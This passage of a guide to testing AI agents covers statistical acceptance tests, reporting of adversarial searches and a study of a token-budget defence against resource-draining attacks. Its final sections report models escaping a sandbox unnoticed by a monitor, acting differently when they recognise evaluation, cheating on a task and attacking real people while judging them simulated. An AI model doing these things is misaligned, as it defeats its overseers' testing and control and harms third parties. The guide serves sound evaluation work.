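The tester accepts the system if the score reaches 20 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/20. The score is a test martingale, like the one for runtime monitors, but here it rises with evidence that the system is good. A system that fails at least 1% of the time therefore has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, and one that fails at most 0.1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of being rejected.

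A system with no failures reaches a score of 20 and passes after 332 runs. Each failure adds about 255 runs to that total. Two failures before the 178th clean run lead to rejection, so a system that fails 5% of its runs is usually rejected after about 40. A fixed-length plan that limits both kinds of error to 5% takes 628 runs and allows two failures, so a system with no failures passes the sequential test in about half as many runs. If the tester runs out of money before the score reaches either limit, the result is inconclusive.

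Repeating long runs hundreds of times is still impractical. If each run has to last two weeks because the agent condenses its memory every Sunday, 299 runs would take more than 11 years one after another. A tester who runs ten copies in parallel and sees no failures can claim only that the failure rate is below 26%. Thousands of requests within those ten runs don't lower that figure much, because requests that share a memory can fail together.

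### When runs are not independent

Dependence also arises when the tester has too few tasks. Suppose the tester has 30 tasks and runs each one ten times, for 300 runs. A task that trips up the agent once will often do so again, so the repeats carry less information than new tasks would. The correlation $\rho$ between repeats of the same task measures this. It is 0 if the task makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if all the repeats of a task always end in the same way. With $m$ repeats per task and $\rho = 0.3$, the effective number of runs is

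$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 81.$$

The upper bound after a clean result is then $3/81$, or 3.7%, instead of 1%.

Repeating the same 30 tasks more times barely helps, because the effective number of runs can't exceed $30/0.3 = 100$ and the bound therefore never falls below 3%. To support "below 1%", the tester needs either 111 tasks run ten times each, for 1,110 runs in total, or 299 tasks run once each. A few repeats are still useful for telling a task that always fails from one that fails occasionally.

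The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only approximate for rare failures. A test with no failures gives no estimate of $\rho$, because every run ended the same way. The tester has to take a value from an earlier test that had some failures, or assume a cautious one. At $\rho = 1$, the 300 runs count as 30, and the bound is 10%. The same caution applies to 300 tasks generated from 30 templates.

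### Why attackers need a different report

These bounds don't cover hostile input, because an attacker doesn't pick messages at random. Suppose one phrase makes the agent approve any refund, and it occurs in one ordinary request in a million. A test with 299 ordinary requests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every message and make the agent fail every time.

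After 2,000 failed attacks, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.15%, but that bound doesn't cover the next attacker, who will make different attempts. Counting people instead of attempts can give a valid bound. If 30 independently recruited testers each spend two weeks on the agent and none succeeds, the same rule implies that at most about 10% of similar testers would succeed under the same conditions. This result is still weak evidence about an attacker who is more skilled or has six months.

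For hostile input, the tester should therefore describe the search in place of a failure rate:

| What to report | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Search method | Four people wrote messages by hand, then a program varied the most promising ones |
| Budget | 5,000 attempts over ten days, each up to 2,000 words |
| Knowledge of the system | All monitor thresholds and the refund policy, but not the model's weights |
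| Worst case found | One request used 14 times the ordinary number of tokens; no unauthorised refund |

The tester should report the worst case found even if it breaks no clause, because it shows how much margin is left. The tester should also record when the search found it. If the search was still finding worse cases on the last day, the budget was too small.

### The Bounded Autonomy study

A customer can read published results in the same way. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a defence against input that drains an agent's resources. It relies on trusted software, the host, which the agent cannot alter:

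1. Before the run, the host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and decides which ones depend on others.
2. Each subtask gets a single allowance of tokens when it starts. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask brings no more.
3. Before each model call, a gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use.
4. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the business records before it unlocks the next one.
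5. If the allowance runs out, or the gateway detects repeated errors or calls without progress, the host freezes the subtask and may attempt a recovery.

The host sets the allowances from ordinary runs on training tasks. For each task it takes the subtask that needed the most tokens, then calculates a level $\hat{Y}$ near the top 5% of those figures, with a correction for error. If $q$ is the reservation for a subtask's first model call, the allowance is

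$$B = 1.02 \times \max(\hat{Y}, q).$$

Most subtasks therefore get more than they need, which should keep false halts rare.

Recovery has its own pool, 10% of the run's total token limit. All subtasks share it, nothing can refill it, and the host makes at most three attempts per run. Before each attempt, the host reconciles outside actions with the business records, then rebuilds the agent's context without the suspect content. At every moment, the total limit $H$ satisfies

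$$H = \text{spent} + \text{reserved} + \text{unspent allowances} + \text{unallocated} + \text{recovery pool}.$$

No term can be negative, so spending cannot exceed $H$ however the agent behaves, as long as the host and the token counts are trustworthy.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the defence on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. Their test set had 127 tasks: 45 in telecoms, 39 in retail, 20 each for an airline and a bank, and 3 in a small mock setting. For comparison, they ran an agent with the same subtasks but without the allowances, the checks or the recovery. They used three attacks, each at four intensities:

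| Attack | What the agent received | Intensities |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An extra 128 KiB message after a tool call, telling it to keep complete records | 1 to 4 messages per task |
| Tool output | One tool reply padded with repetitive text | 64, 128, 256 or 512 KiB |
| False errors | A made-up timeout with advice to retry, although the tool never ran | 1 to 4 errors per task |

These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-Flash on clean input and at the highest intensity of each attack:

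| Input | Mean tokens per task, undefended | Mean tokens per task, defended | Effect of the defence on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% for both) |
| Context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower (43% against 57%) |
| Tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher (48% against 43%) |

The defence made the most difference against large tool outputs, where it kept the mean between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens at every intensity. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cut the highest mean from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. But under the heaviest context and false-error attacks, the defended DeepSeek agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one.

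### Judging the defended agent by the specification

The refund agent's specification allows up to twice the ordinary token use and requires at least 70% of the ordinary completion rate. The defended agent with Qwen can therefore use at most about 360,000 tokens and must complete at least 53% of tasks. This completion requirement is lenient because the agent completes only 76% of tasks on clean input, well below the 96% the specification assumes.

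| Clause | Evidence for the defended agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Service floor | 43% under the heaviest context attack | Missed |
| Resource ceiling | At most 1.2 times ordinary use in the published figures | Met |
| Conditions on state | No separate count of duplicate or unauthorised actions | Untested |
| Time to respond | No measured time from the first sign of trouble to a stop | Untested |
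| Time to recover | No requests after an attack had ended | Untested |
| False halts | No count of interruptions on clean input | Untested |

The undefended agent does better on these two clauses under the heaviest context attack. It uses 1.5 times the ordinary number of tokens, under the ceiling, and completes 57% of tasks, above the floor. Only the largest tool outputs, at five times ordinary use, clearly push it over the ceiling. A customer who expected long hostile messages but controlled all the tools might be better off without the defence.

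The specification's floor applies when up to 30% of tool calls fail, so a customer would have to decide whether it also covers the context attack. The false-error attack is closer to the failures the specification describes. The defended agent's 48% is also below the floor under that attack, but the floor may not apply, because four errors are more than 30% of calls if the agent makes fewer than 14 in a task. Chen, Lyu and colleagues don't report the number of calls per task.

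Each overall percentage is based on 127 tasks. The defended agent's 43% is about 55 tasks, and its 95% interval, allowing for chance alone, is roughly 34% to 52%. The top of that interval is just below the floor, so the agent very probably missed it, but this isn't certain because the floor is also an estimate. The undefended agent's 57% has an interval of 48% to 66%, which does not establish that it passed. The 5-point gain under false errors is about six tasks and the 3-point loss under large tool outputs is about four, so either could be due to chance.

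Results for individual areas are even weaker evidence. Each airline task accounts for 5 percentage points of the airline score. In the mock setting, the defence cut token use by 44%, but on only three tasks. Chen, Lyu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't state whether they repeated any runs. Even if they had counted false halts and found none in 127 clean tasks, the upper bound on the false-halt rate would have been 2.4%, nearly five times the limit.

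To check the clauses on state and handovers, the tester would need to sort the failures. The benchmark checks the final state of the records, so it would probably count both a duplicate refund and a task that the host had safely frozen as failures. With 57% of tasks failing under the heaviest context attack, the difference between those two outcomes matters more than the completion rate.

The attacks also used the same content in every context message, and nobody adjusted it after seeing the defence respond. The token limit should still hold against a cleverer attacker, because it depends on arithmetic done outside the agent. The completion rate might fall, however, since an attacker who knew about the three recovery attempts could try to cause a fourth interruption.

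### How much the recovery pool contributed

Chen, Lyu and colleagues also ran the defended agent without recovery. These results for Qwen combine all four intensities:

| Attack | Frozen subtasks that recovered | Share of the recovery pool used | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 77% | 39% | 58% | 21% |
| Tool output | 81% | 19% | 64% | 23% |
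| False errors | 59% | 32% | 55% | 31% |

Without recovery, fixed allowances would have kept costs down by abandoning most of the work. The recovery pool restored much of the service, and on average more than 60% of the pool was left over, though a few runs may still have emptied it. The first column counts only the subtasks that the host admitted to recovery. Without the number of subtasks behind each percentage, a reader can't tell whether 81% and 59% differ by more than chance.

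All three completion rates with recovery are above the 53% floor, but the context attack's 58% is an average that includes 43% at its highest intensity, four messages. At one to three messages, the defended agent did about as well as the undefended one or slightly better, so it fell behind suddenly at four. The limit of three recovery attempts may be the reason, although the defended Qwen agent did not fall behind when given four false errors. A tester could check by raising the limit to four and repeating the four-message context attack.

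### Pass, conditional pass and fail

The tester should write down what each verdict requires before the first run. For the refund agent, the rules might be:

- Pass: every clause has evidence at every level of stress in its range, and each confidence bound lies on the right side of its limit.
- Conditional pass: the evidence supports a narrower use than the customer asked for, and software enforces the narrower use.
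- Fail: any breach of a condition on state, or any confidence bound that lies wholly on the wrong side of its limit.

If there is too little evidence on a clause, more runs are needed, and the system has not passed until they are complete. By these rules, the defended Qwen agent fails if the customer requires the service floor to hold under four hostile messages. If the customer drops that requirement, the agent still hasn't passed, because four clauses remain untested.

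A system that issues one duplicate refund in 1,000 runs fails the test, even though its failure rate may well be below 1%. If the tester finds the cause and the designer fixes it, the earlier clean runs are evidence only about the old version of the system.

A conditional pass needs a condition that somebody can check. "The agent can look up orders but cannot issue refunds" qualifies because the payment system can reject the agent's refund requests. A promise that staff will watch the agent closely does not. If the designer instead adds a new safeguard, such as cutting every tool reply to 16 KiB, the tester has to run the attacks again with the limit in place, since it may also cut off text that the agent needs.

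The report should list every attempt at the test, including failed ones. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a failure. If the supplier can take the test ten times and submit the best result, that chance rises to 40%.

### When a pass expires

A pass covers the configuration that the tester examined. After a change, these are reasonable minimum retests:

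| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The whole test, including calibration of the monitor |
| New or altered tool | Faults and hostile replies from that tool, conditions on state, resource use |
| New instructions or agent software | Service floor, error handling, false halts |
| New monitor threshold | Time to respond, false halts, known attacks |
| Much more traffic | Queues, recovery and the capacity of the fallback |

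A new model requires the most work because a monitor that worked well on the old model can fail on the new one. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

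In one of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor watched only their actions. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A customer should check whether a report gives escapes as a percentage of all runs or only of the attempts carried out.

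In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues calculated separate allowances for each model and area of work, and the gateway ends a run if the model or a tool's description doesn't match the verified configuration. Customers could do something similar by storing the model version, instructions, tools and thresholds with the verdict, and having software switch to the fallback when any of them changes. This won't detect a supplier altering a model without changing its name, but sending the agent the same few hundred requests every week might reveal the change.

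A pass should also expire, perhaps after a year, even if nobody changes the system, because customers' requests will drift from the recorded load and attackers will find methods the testers didn't try.

### Models that recognise tests

A test result predicts a system's behaviour in service only if the system behaves the same way when tested. That is a reasonable assumption for a steering controller, but less so for a language model, which can often recognise a test. According to 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

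A model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites the institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the transcripts for suspicion will therefore miss most cases where the model recognized a test.

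It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal signals judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing on the size or direction of the effect.

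In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

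*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in deployment. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

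These results may be compatible, since the line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured. An agent's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than its awareness that it is being tested. If the refund agent guesses that the test is about fraud, it may hand more requests to clerks than it would in service, and the tester would then overestimate false halts and underestimate unauthorised refunds.

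A tester can check whether suspecting a test changes the agent's behavior by running the same tasks with and without a line that describes the test. It takes about 430 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a change in a rate from 10% to 5%. But if the agent already suspects a test in nearly every run, adding the line may change nothing, even if that suspicion affects its behavior.

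The customer can avoid this problem by comparing the test with real service. It can let the agent handle a small share of live requests, with a clerk approving each refund, and compare the agent's handovers, token use and mistakes with those in the test. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track this kind of gap between testing and real service directly. Realistic inputs help narrow the gap, so the test should use recorded requests and plausible order histories instead of a customer called "Test User 1".

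Breaches should count as failures even if the model believed that nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of the institute's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of failure.

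A clean run is weaker evidence if the agent may have detected that it was being tested, except when the test concerns limits enforced by software outside the agent. For example, a gateway that allows only 20 paid calls will block the 21st whether or not the agent has detected the test.
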